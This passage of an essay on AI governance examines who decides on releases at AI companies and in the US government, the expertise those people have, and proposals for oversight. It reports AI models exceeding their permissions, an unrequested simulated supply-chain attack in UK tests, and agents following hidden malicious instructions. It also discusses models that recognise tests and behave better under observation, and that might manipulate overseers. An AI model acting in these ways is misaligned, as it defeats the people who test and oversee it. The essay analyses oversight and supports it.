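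Experts inside a programme are also poorly placed to say when it should end, because they are usually the people who most want it to work. By the end of 1944, American intelligence officers had found papers showing that Germany was far from having the bomb the Americans had feared. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left Los Alamos that December because he no longer had a reason to be there, but hardly anyone else left. Germany surrendered in the same week that the Interim Committee began its work, and nobody in charge seems to have asked whether the programme still needed to produce a weapon for use.

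A principal can ask at the start for a written statement of the programme's purpose and the facts that would make that purpose obsolete, and give someone outside the programme the job of watching for them. A review date is of little use without such a person. China's 1980 open letter on the one-child policy said that in thirty years the pressure of population growth would ease and the country could adopt a different policy. Fertility was already below replacement level by the early 1990s, and groups of Chinese demographers appealed to the government from 2004 to relax the rule, but it kept the policy until the end of 2015.

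## Who directs AI development in 2026

Governments started most of the programmes described so far, and a president or prime minister could end them. Private companies develop the most capable AI systems. The heads of these companies decide what to build, raise the money and approve the releases, so each does much of the political principal's job as well as the programme head's. Voters can't remove them, and at some of the companies the other shareholders can't either.

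### The heads of the companies

| Company | Head | Training | Research record |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | Left Stanford after two years of computer science | None of note; ran Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | Doctorate in physics from Princeton, on the electrical activity of nerve cells | Led research at OpenAI; co-author of papers on GPT-3 and on how models improve with size |
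| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis | Computer science at Cambridge; doctorate in cognitive neuroscience from University College London | Shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for predicting the shapes of proteins with AI |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with Alexandr Wang in charge of AI | Both left university without a degree | None of note; Wang founded Scale AI, which prepares training data |
| xAI, part of SpaceX since February 2026 | Elon Musk | Bachelor's degrees in physics and economics | None in AI; long experience of running engineering companies |

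Amodei and Hassabis are expert leaders in Goodall's sense, although Hassabis answers to Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, who trained as an engineer. The others are lay leaders who depend on senior scientists. Altman relies on Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who holds a doctorate in computer science. Zuckerberg hired Shengjia Zhao from OpenAI in 2025 to be chief scientist of Meta's new laboratory. Musk had less continuity. Half of xAI's twelve founders had left by February 2026, including Jimmy Ba, who helped invent one of the most widely used methods of training neural networks.

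An expert head can examine whether a safety test measures what the staff think it measures, while Altman or Zuckerberg would probably have to ask someone else. But Amodei and Hassabis have spent years managing rather than doing research, and AI changes faster than gravitational-wave physics did when Collins fell behind it. Amodei also helped write the research that his company's strategy is based on, which may make him slower to doubt it. Five companies are far too few to show whether expert heads make safer decisions.

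### Who can stop a release

OpenAI has the clearest arrangement on paper. Its Safety and Security Committee can delay a model's release until the company addresses the committee's concerns. The chair is Zico Kolter, who heads the machine-learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. In late 2025 the other members were Adam D'Angelo, a computer scientist who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer. When OpenAI restructured that autumn, the attorneys general of California and Delaware insisted that the committee keep its power to halt releases. Kolter sits on the board of the non-profit foundation that controls the company, but can attend the company's board meetings only as an observer.

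The committee has the right to decide, but it needs information and staff support to use that right. OpenAI's earlier board lacked information when ChatGPT launched in 2022 and staff support when it dismissed Altman a year later. Helen Toner, one of its members, later said that the directors learned about the launch from Twitter. Altman was back within five days of his dismissal because almost all the staff threatened to leave with him. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the board had formal authority but Altman had real authority. A lack of expertise doesn't explain the board's defeat, because one of the four directors who voted against Altman was Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and among the most distinguished researchers in the field.

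Anthropic's safety policy in force in 2025 gave the final decision on a release to two physicists, Amodei and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who oversees the policy. They had to tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that can appoint most of the directors, about their decision. In early 2026 the trustees came from public health, international development, national security and law. Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on AI safety, was one of the first trustees but left in 2024 to work for the US government's AI institute. The people who approve releases at Anthropic therefore have more technical expertise than the trustees who could have them replaced.

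The board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, includes John Hennessy, who won the Turing Award in computing, and Frances Arnold, who won a Nobel Prize in chemistry. However, councils of Google DeepMind's own executives and researchers review its models, and it is unclear how often a release decision reaches the Alphabet board. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta and Musk controls SpaceX, so a technically qualified director at either company could advise against a release but could not easily prevent it.

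### OpenAI and GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. Reuters relayed the Wall Street Journal's account in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Astra was an updated version of the company's most capable model, which can carry out long tasks on a computer by itself. In internal tests, Astra did not reliably keep to what it had permission to do.

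A chief executive with no research training can understand that finding. Nobody has to know how a neural network works to see the problem with an assistant that goes into systems it has no permission to enter. The harder part is deciding how reliable is reliable enough. Suppose that testers give a model 30,000 tasks and it never strays. If its true rate of straying were 1 in 10,000, the chance of such a clean record would be

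(1 − 0.0001)³⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

so the testers could be about 95 per cent confident that the rate was lower than that. If customers then gave the model 10 million tasks a day, it might still stray almost 1,000 times a day. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the model does when it strays, since opening the wrong file is very different from breaking into another company's network. These numbers are only illustrative. They also assume that the test tasks resemble real work and that the model behaves no better when it can tell that it is in a test, which models often can.

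If OpenAI followed the procedure it published in 2025, an internal group of safety specialists assessed the results and made a recommendation, the company's leaders decided, and Kolter's committee could have reversed their decision. It is unclear which of them made the final decision in September, or how often the model had gone outside its limits. The reported reason suggests that OpenAI asked for evidence that the model would stay within its limits, rather than proof that it would do harm. On the night before the Challenger launch, NASA's managers had instead asked for proof that launching was unsafe.

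OpenAI soon released a successor. By late November, *AI #196*, an issue of thezvi's newsletter, discussed Astra 6.2 as already on the market. OpenAI may have corrected the fault, added controls around the model, or decided to tolerate more straying than it had in September. Outsiders could distinguish these possibilities by comparing the two versions' results on the same tests.

### From Sacks to Clayton

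President Trump's first adviser on AI was David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former senior PayPal executive with degrees in economics and law. He left the post in March 2026. Particle News' *white house names first 13 to rebooted science council* describes his time in it as a 130-day stint, the most a temporary federal employee can work in a year. He then became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), so he kept a formal route to the president.

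On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", so the name doesn't refer specifically to machines cleverer than people. According to The Indian Express, Clayton has degrees in engineering and law from the University of Pennsylvania. He didn't make a career in engineering but worked as a corporate lawyer on mergers and share offerings, and was involved in the sale of the investment bank Bear Stearns during the financial crisis. He later chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, and served as a federal prosecutor in New York. He had been director of national intelligence for only a few months when Trump chose him to lead the force.

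Three other officials lead the Force with him: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a former Uber executive; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office and was previously a managing partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. All four have law degrees. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth among the members, with Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as outside participants. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

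The Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend how the government should respond. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, counts the 120 days from the adoption of its charter on 15 October, which makes the report due in mid-February 2027. It had not appeared by early December.

Clayton's background suits part of this work quite well. One of his priorities is a system for companies to report incidents to the government. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) describes how he used a recent case to argue for it. During tests between May and August, Anthropic's AI agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website. Clayton said that he had told the company to help repair the affected systems, and that a developer is responsible for what its product does. His experience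 as a lawyer and SEC chairman prepares him to settle who is responsible and to make companies disclose bad news, but not to judge whether the next model is likely to do something worse.

KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* reports that Clayton rejected calls to pause AI development because other countries would carry on. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) quotes his view that "the risk of not being first is high". This is partly a judgement about China, a subject that an intelligence director may know better than most AI researchers. But it also assumes that whoever builds the most powerful systems first will be able to control them, a technical question on which researchers disagree.

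The Democrats quoted in the Hindustan Times criticised the Force rather than Clayton's knowledge. Representative Lori Trahan said that it lacked a lasting strategy with authority from Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer wondered whether it was a public-relations exercise. Kupor answered a similar charge in an interview with the news site Axios, arguing that fixed rules would soon be out of date and that the group was not writing a "Ph.D. dissertation" (Curi, 2026, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*). He is right that a law written around one year's models may not fit the next year's. But a government that plans to adjust its approach as it learns needs more technical staff than one that passes a law and leaves it alone, because somebody has to notice what has changed.

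### Where the Force gets its technical advice

None of the leaders, members or outside participants named in these reports is an AI researcher. The White House has released little detail about the Force, and by early December it had not publicly identified a technical director or scientific staff. The Force is chartered to coordinate agencies and could borrow specialists from them. Clayton's main job also gives him access to the National Security Agency, which employs many mathematicians and computer-security experts. It is not publicly known whether they brief him on AI models.

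The Force has asked PCAST to assess three kinds of risk: cyberattacks and damage to critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and failures of control and accountability in the models. Sacks is leading the study, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. The council's members include Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Lisa Su of its rival AMD and Mark Zuckerberg, as TweakTown's *Meet the White House's 'Avengers' team* reported when Trump appointed them. Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, and the investor Marc Andreessen are also members. Many of the members know a great deal about computing. The first list of members included John Martinis, a physicist who won a Nobel Prize in 2025 for work on quantum circuits, but no academic specialist in AI safety.

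Most of the technology executives and investors on the council would lose money if the government slowed AI development. Because they compete, they might point out dangers in each other's products. But they are probably biased in the same direction on how much to restrict the whole industry, and Krishna and Morgan found a second opinion useless in that case. The initial list left out Altman and Musk. Amodei, who had called for government safeguards, appears in neither that list nor the Force's published membership.

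Trump does hear some disagreement within his administration. Curi describes one camp, including Bessent and Wiles, that has quietly encouraged some oversight, and another, including Sacks and Michael, that worries about slowing companies down or reducing competition. However, KUNR reports that Sacks has supported the idea of companies slowing down, and quotes him telling their heads to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He may well object only to a slowdown imposed by the government.

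The people wary of intervention hold the posts that deal with technical information. Sacks leads the risk study, and Michael leads the committee that decides how companies will warn the government about breaches and other failures. Bessent and Wiles can argue with them about policy, but would have trouble challenging their technical claims without staff of their own. It is not publicly known who explains model test results to Trump, Wiles, Ferguson or Kupor, or whether any of them has met a scientist who disagrees with the Force's advice.

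In December, after meeting the companies, the White House repeated the government's assessment that their recent discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank transfers and private messages secret (Reuters, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). The assessment may be correct, and the government employs people who could make it. But the statement, as Reuters reported it, did not identify who had made the assessment or their evidence, and it came out of a meeting with the companies whose discoveries had caused the worry.

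### The institutes that can test models

Three government bodies can examine AI models themselves, to different degrees. The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department. Its director in the spring of 2026 was Chris Fall, a neuroscientist who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science. CAISI can test any model whose developer publishes the underlying files. In 2025 it ran several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on its own computers. Agents built on the most secure of these were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions hidden in their work as agents built on the American models it tested.

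CAISI needs the companies' permission to test unreleased American models. Curi reports that voluntary reviews run by the Commerce Department have covered leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The government therefore has people who have tested these systems directly, but any link between them and the Force is hard to see from outside. According to the announcements of the Force's committees, their leaders are Michael from the Pentagon, Kupor from the personnel office and Ferguson from the FTC. The risk study went to PCAST.

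Britain's AI Security Institute has more researchers of its own. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, was its interim director at the start of 2026, and Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the institute gave a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra a hacking exercise in a simulated network, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, the model completed an attack that nobody had asked for on targets outside the exercise, through software those targets relied on, compared with 6.3 per cent for an older OpenAI model.

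The same kind of fault led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, and here an outside body measured it and published the results. A minister with no technical training could see from the two figures that the newer model was more than four times as likely to exceed its instructions in that test, but would still need someone to explain how much protection the missing filters normally give. The institute depended on OpenAI to hand over the model early, and it has no power to block a release.

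The European Union's AI Office has the strongest powers. Lucilla Sioli, an economist and long-serving European Commission official, has led it since 2024. From August 2026 the EU's AI Act allows the Commission to demand access to a general-purpose model, evaluate it, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. The Office has had to buy much of the expertise needed for this work. In 2025 it invited outside teams to bid for contracts worth about €9 million to help it build tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. A panel of independent scientists can also alert it to risks. An official who can order a test but can't judge its quality is in much the same position as HealthCare.gov's managers were with their consultants' reviews.

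### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX signed a voluntary agreement on the control of advanced AI. Each company promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to check its compliance. The agreement has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding".

Trump and the executives made the decision. Press accounts of the White House meeting mention company heads and politicians, including House Speaker Mike Johnson, but no technical assessment of what an auditor could find. Much of the decision was properly political, since it concerned who should supervise private companies and how much the government should interfere. Trump had already rejected new regulation as a handicap in the competition with China. But whether the arrangement can work depends on how well anyone can test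 these systems.

Kupor and other officials believe that outside audits and direct reports to boards carry consequences under securities law that rival traditional regulation, according to Curi. If a company falsely tells investors that it has effective controls, they can sue it and the SEC can punish it. Clayton knows this system well, and Hindustan Times reports that he has pointed to the risk-management methods of the SEC and the Federal Reserve as models. The threat is weaker for companies that don't sell shares to the public, because they have to disclose much less. Securities law also punishes companies for misleading investors rather than for building something dangerous, so a company that described its poor controls honestly might avoid liability.

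Financial audits work because accountants have detailed rules for how a company must record its income and debts. An auditor can check a sample of transactions against bank statements. AI auditors have no comparable rules, but they can confirm that a company ran the tests it promised and did not hide the results. Researchers do not yet know whether those tests would reveal a model that behaves well only when someone is watching, and an auditor may know less about this problem than the company does.

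On 3 December, the leaders of Trump's AI task force and the companies agreed on the first deadlines under a nonbinding accord, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), which quotes the news site Semafor. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for introducing controls. The controls are supposed to monitor how models behave in critical areas and stop them from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. The minimum standards for these controls are not due until 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same date. The companies will therefore choose auditors before settling what the auditors should measure.

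The companies also choose and pay the auditors, just as the shuttle programme paid for many of its own safety checks. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress reduced this problem in American financial auditing by having independent directors, rather than managers, hire a listed company's auditors and by creating a public board to inspect audit firms. Clayton oversaw that board when he chaired the SEC. He and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director and also a lawyer, now lead the working group on implementing the accord, so Clayton is well placed to ask for the same protections.

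Even with those protections, Clayton would need advice on which auditors are competent. Few organisations outside the companies have tested the most advanced models, and some of the best-qualified people have worked for the developers or hope to. The accord gives the government no power to reject a weak auditor. Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own AI task force to coordinate its cases and serve as its contact with the Force. Prosecutors usually act after something has gone wrong, and they would need technical experts to establish what the company knew before it released the model.

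## Who should decide about AI, and with what knowledge

Jay Clayton and the heads of the AI companies hold their power through appointment or ownership. People disagree about who should hold that power and what the holders would need to know. Some want technical experts to have the final say over dangerous systems. Others would leave the decision to lay officials and give them better staff. Critics of both positions think governments already defer too much to technologists. Some of the companies want to keep making the decisions while outsiders monitor them from inside the company.

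### Experts with votes

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, imagines that the US government has taken control of the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work. She takes no position on whether it should, but proposes that a civilian board of technical experts oversee such a project. Congress would give the board legal power to stop the project from training a larger model or deploying a new one.

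The technical teams would have to bring the board a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe for a particular use. The board would vote before training began, before the project's own staff used the model, and whenever someone wanted to give the model access to more systems or data. Any technician could briefly halt a training run. More senior people would have to approve a longer halt, and the board would decide whether to resume. If a team could not make its case, the work would stop without anyone having to prove that the system was dangerous, as Thiokol's engineers had to do with the shuttle's seals.

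Approval would need a supermajority. To illustrate the effect with invented figures, suppose five members vote on a model with a hidden fault, and each independently has a 40 per cent chance of missing the fault and voting yes. The model would pass about 32 per cent of the time under a simple majority, but about 9 per cent of the time if approval required four votes. The stricter rule also blocks more good models. If each member has an 80 per cent chance of approving a sound model, that model passes 94 per cent of the time by simple majority and only 74 per cent under the stricter rule. If all five members rely on the same briefing and miss the fault together, the faulty model passes 40 per cent of the time under either rule.

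Hastings-Woodhouse contrasts her AI board with the Interim Committee of 1945, whose panel of four physicists could only advise. But that committee also had technical experts among its full members, and their membership did not make it cautious. A closer model is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees American nuclear-weapons plants. By law, its members must be respected experts in nuclear safety, and no more than three of the five can come from one party. The Energy Department must respond to its recommendations but can reject them, so the AI board would be considerably more powerful.

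Hastings-Woodhouse admits that the large-scale risks of AI, unlike nuclear safety, have no recognised experts. She cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk. Familiarity with those ideas strongly predicted how they saw the danger. She would therefore choose board members for their understanding of these risks rather than for their general record in machine learning. This is reasonable, since people can't assess an argument they have never heard. But it would probably fill the board with people who were already worried, because worried people are more likely to study the subject. A president who wanted faster progress could instead appoint eminent researchers who had never studied these risks, and could also claim that the board was expert.

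Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think a national AI project would be unacceptably dangerous. Among about 400 research questions, they ask what the leadership of such a project should look like and how to make sure its leaders care about catastrophic risks, a concern that technical training does not guarantee.

Hastings-Woodhouse would confine the board to technical safety and leave strategy to others, though she acknowledges that there is no clear line between them. She would also have the board set the acceptable level of risk, which is harder to defend. American reactor designers must show that they expect a large-scale core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. Engineers can estimate whether a design meets that limit, but by Weinberg's reasoning no experiment can show that once in 10,000 years is rare enough. An elected principal could set the limit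 for AI in advance and leave the board to judge whether a model met it.

### The atomic scientists as a warning

Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis offer a historical argument for giving experts power. They studied how the atomic scientists tried to influence nuclear policy, and concluded that a person can reliably affect decisions only by being the one who makes them, even if that person has fame, access and good arguments.

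In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr wanted the Allies to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb, in the hope of avoiding an arms race. He was famous, had access to Allied leaders and arguably had good arguments. According to Ord, Bohr persuaded Roosevelt, but Churchill blocked the idea. The two leaders then agreed to put Bohr under surveillance.

Lerangis's *Leo Szilard’s Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class* (Palladium, 2021) describes another failed attempt. In 1945, Szilard travelled to South Carolina to see James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state. Szilard proposed that a group of scientists advise the cabinet directly on nuclear weapons. Byrnes wrote that Szilard's manner and his wish to take part in policy had made "an unfavorable impression".

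Vannevar Bush, by contrast, moved to Washington before the war and learned how the government worked. In 1940 he won over Harry Hopkins, Roosevelt's closest adviser, who took him to see the president. Roosevelt approved Bush's new weapons-research organisation in under ten minutes. Bush later agreed with critics that he had bypassed the established channels, but he did not let anyone bypass him. When Ernest Lawrence pressed him about fission, Bush told him to use the organisation's procedures or stay outside it.

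Bush's career supports only part of the argument. He had real power over which weapons the United States developed, but, as Palladium notes, he generally left policy to the generals and politicians. That restraint was part of what made him acceptable, so a scientist who wants to decide what a technology is for could not simply copy him. Other scientists changed decisions without holding any office. Frisch and Peierls set off the British programme with a memorandum, and Szilard helped to win civilian control of atomic energy after the war. The scientists disagreed among themselves about using the bomb, so their defeats do not show that they should have made the decision.

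The scientists did decide one enormous question by themselves. In the summer of 1942, Edward Teller realised that the heat of a nuclear explosion might start a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the sea and burn the whole planet. Oppenheimer told Arthur Compton, and further calculations convinced the group, correctly, that this could not happen. But Ord points out that wartime secrecy prevented outside review, and that the scientists had reasons to want that answer.

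Ord compares the 1942 ignition calculation with one for Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen-bomb test in 1954. The designers assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute nothing, and the bomb exploded with three times the force they had predicted. He suggests that a separate team should have worked on the ignition problem in 1942, and that another group should have looked for the strongest reasons not to proceed. A lay leader could have ordered both without understanding the physics, if someone had told him about the problem.

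### How far the wartime precedent carries over

Writers on AI often borrow from nuclear history, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so. Hatz lists the usual objections to the comparison: private companies dominate AI, software is harder to monitor than uranium, progress is faster, and people agree far less about the dangers of AI than they did about those of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. She still thinks the comparison is useful, partly because it can show when a policy that worked for nuclear technology would fail for AI.

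The differences mostly make the leaders' job harder. Groves could recruit from most of the country's universities, and he could send Conant and Tolman to inspect a laboratory in which neither owned shares. Officials now compete with rich companies for specialists and often have to ask a company's staff about its own product, so they have a greater need for some technical knowledge of their own.

Experts in 1941 were also very uncertain about the critical mass, but they agreed on which measurement would narrow the range of estimates. Researchers who disagree about whether people could lose control of AI have no comparable measurement to wait for.

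The contrast is weaker for the 1930s. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the most eminent nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed atomic power as "moonshine", and Szilard thought of the chain reaction soon after reading about his remark. According to Ord, Szilard and Enrico Fermi later argued over whether to keep the idea secret, and each believed he was being conservative. Fermi meant that scientists should play down an unproven possibility, while Szilard meant that they should take precautions in case it was real. Ord noticed the same confusion among AI researchers at a conference in 2015. A leader who hears that an estimate is conservative should ask whether it errs towards assuming slow progress or towards assuming danger.

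Anyone could also tell whether Groves had met his goal, because his factories had to produce a certain weight of metal and the bomb had to explode. AI developers can roughly measure what a model can do, but they have no equivalent of the 1945 desert test for safety, because a model that has done no harm so far may do some next month. Much of what Groves did well, such as pressing for output and refusing to wait for certainty, would help a company build a powerful model sooner but would do much less to show that the model was safe. His success is therefore better evidence that lay leaders can get things built than that they can judge when to hold back.

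Technical knowledge can also go out of date faster in AI than in nuclear physics. The critical mass of uranium-235 is the same now as it was in 1942, so a leader who had learned it could go on using it, whereas a fact about one AI model may be false of its successor a few months later.

### Lay officials with technical staff

Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, compared policy documents from the European Union, the United States and China with what researchers could do, and found that many of the rules depended on tools that did not exist. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with standard, up-to-date methods. But many kinds of risk had no evaluations, and for others nobody was sure that the evaluations measured the right thing. The EU and the United States wanted developers to report very large training runs, but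 neither had a way to detect an unreported one. American and Chinese rules called for protecting personal data, but no method could reliably stop a language model from revealing such data under a determined attack.

Trump has since revoked the American order that Reuel and colleagues examined, but their argument does not depend on it. They want governments to employ more technical people to advise on which risks matter, turn broad aims into precise requirements, and check that developers comply. They also accept that governing AI involves value judgements that research cannot settle. A specialist on a minister's staff could at least warn her that a bill requires a test that nobody can yet perform. Hiring specialists would not produce that test, so Reuel and colleagues also want governments and researchers to direct more work at such gaps.

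Officials could also learn more themselves. Mittelsteadt (2023), in *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy*, supports a bill to train federal managers in AI. He also describes a State Department trial in which diplomats study one technology for several years in return for credit on their employment records and possibly an advantage in promotion. Collins's work suggests that a course can give a manager popular understanding, whereas several years among practitioners might bring a diplomat close to interactional expertise. That expertise would begin to fade when the diplomat moved to another post.

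### Too much deference, and to whom

Mittelsteadt, a computer scientist at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, accepts that government needs technical staff. He mainly objects that it puts technologists in charge of questions outside their field. In 2023, 22 of the 26 members of the White House's National AI Advisory Committee were technologists, academic computer scientists or Silicon Valley executives.

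Mittelsteadt's most detailed example is a task force that Congress set up to plan a shared national computing resource for AI researchers. Congress required its 12 leaders to be technical experts. They wrote a 104-page report that gave detailed plans for running the resource but only two paragraphs on the problem it was meant to solve. Whether high computing costs keep newcomers out of AI is a question for economists. Mittelsteadt thinks the costs are usually not a serious barrier, and that the experts designed a product without checking whether anyone needed it. Many academic researchers would dispute his view of the costs, but even if they are right, his criticism that the report didn't establish the need still holds.

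The complaint is out of date in one respect, since lawyers and investors now lead the White House's work on AI. Mittelsteadt's count also mixes scientists with executives. As one example of deference to technical experts, he cites how politicians welcomed Sam Altman's proposal to license powerful models. They were deferring to a company head with good information and a large stake in the answer, not to a scientist, and appointing fewer computer scientists to committees would not prevent that.

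Another remedy is to ask members of the public through a citizens' jury. Organisers recruit people who roughly reflect the population, have experts brief them and answer their questions, and let them deliberate for several days. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer et al., 2021) describes two British juries of 18 people each that compared more accurate AI systems with ones that could better explain their results. The jurors preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching donated kidneys to patients, but valued explanations at least as much as accuracy for recruitment and criminal justice. They could reach these views without knowing how to train a neural network, and a computer scientist could not have worked out the right balance from data.

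Juries are better suited to advising on general rules than on particular releases. They take months to organise, and one-sided briefings could steer them. A jury could advise on how much risk of cyberattacks people would accept in return for faster medical research, and specialists could then judge whether a model was within that limit. But Burja and Lerangis's warning applies to citizens at least as much as to physicists, because a government can accept a jury's report and then ignore it.

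### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic committed to doing this, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The developers would still make the decisions, but an evaluator who is there every day may notice what a visiting auditor would miss, such as a test that staff quietly dropped after a bad result.

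The developers still have a conflict of interest. If they choose and pay the evaluators, or can dismiss them, the evaluators may be no more independent than the auditors under the White House accord. Even evaluators with another employer may gradually adopt their hosts' view. In 2014 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, an American bank regulator, decided to move some of its examiners out of the large banks where they worked, partly over worries that they would come to identify with the banks. Rickover's representatives in manufacturers' plants answered to him, and he could refuse a bad component. AI evaluators would likewise need an employer with the power to act on what they reported.

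Good evaluators would still leave each company making its own decision. Ord explains the danger through what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. When any of several parties can act alone, the most optimistic one determines what happens. Suppose that a certain kind of model is too dangerous to release, and that each of five companies independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one of them releases it is

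1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41

or 41 per cent. One remedy is for the parties to vote and accept the result. In March 1939, when Szilard and Teller wanted to keep research on the chain reaction secret, Fermi disagreed but went along with the majority. Competing companies have less reason to be so gracious, and competition law might prevent them from agreeing on releases, so a public authority may have to collect their judgements and those of their evaluators.

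### AI systems as advisers

A leader who cannot find an independent expert could ask an AI system, which would help with some of the difficulties earlier leaders had. Boris Johnson could have asked one to explain relative risk as often as he liked, without embarrassment, and could easily have checked a doubling time on a calculator.

There is some evidence that AI systems can help people judge claims they cannot check themselves. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had pairs of language models read a story and argue for different answers to a question about it. People who had not read the story judged the debates and chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without help. Their position was close to that of Goldman's listener, who hears two experts disagree. But the judges could see which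 of the debaters' quotations from the story were genuine, and there is no such text to quote in a dispute about what the next AI model will do.

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their factual claims less accurate. A leader who finds an AI adviser convincing has therefore learned little about whether it is right. Asking several models may not help much, because developers train them on much of the same material and they may make the same mistakes.

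The hardest case is advice about AI itself. Hastings-Woodhouse would let her project's risk team use the project's models for forecasting, with the board's permission. But she would keep the person on duty for emergency halts away from the model in question, in case it had become able to manipulate people. This division seems sensible. A leader can use an AI system to explain a safety report or find gaps in its arithmetic, but should not rely on the system's own assessment of whether it is safe.

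### A model that may recognise its tests

Suppose a company wants to release a model that can work on computers for days at a time. The model has passed 37 of 40 safety tests. However, some of its written reasoning includes comments that a task looks like a test, and the developers suspect that it behaves better when it detects one.

The suspicion is plausible. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues showed models records from both tests and real use. Given one of each, the best model would have picked out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Barnett and Scher warn that advanced systems may fake good behaviour well enough to fool their developers.

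Some invented numbers show how much depends on this. Suppose there was a 20 per cent chance before testing that the model had a serious fault. A sound model would do this well 90 per cent of the time, and a faulty one that could not recognise the tests would do so 10 per cent of the time. The results would then reduce the chance of a fault to

(0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.03

or about 3 per cent. But if a faulty model would recognise the tests and do as well as a sound one, the chance is still 20 per cent, and the tests have shown nothing. If the two possibilities are equally likely, the chance is about 12 per cent.

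An executive who had been a researcher could read the model's reasoning herself and judge whether the remarks mattered. She could have her staff run the same tasks again without the details that mark them as tests. She could also ask them to look inside the model, as Anthropic's researchers did with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. When they suppressed internal patterns connected with recognising a test, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some cases. She would understand what such a result could and could not show.

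She might be less alert to her own conflict of interest. She may have helped to invent the training method, and her company needs the income. She could find a technical explanation for each of the three failures, as Lawrence Mulloy did for the problems with the space shuttle's seals.

A lay official with a strong technical deputy could begin by asking what the three failures had in common. Suppose that the deputy had asked outside specialists, before they saw any results, to pick the ten most realistic tests, and that all three failures were among those ten. If realism made no difference, the chance of this would be

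(10 ÷ 40) × (9 ÷ 39) × (8 ÷ 38) = 0.012

or about 1 in 80. The official can follow that without knowing any machine learning. The deputy would have to add that realistic tests may simply be harder, so the pattern doesn't prove that the model recognised the easier ones. They could then insist on the repeat tests that the researcher would have ordered. The official may also be better than either the researcher or the deputy at asking who would be hurt and what a three-month delay would cost.

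This arrangement depends heavily on one deputy, as Churchill depended on Lindemann. If the deputy's knowledge is out of date, or the deputy hopes to work for the company, the official may never find out. Neither would know if the company had run 60 tests and reported only 40, unless they had the right to inspect its records.

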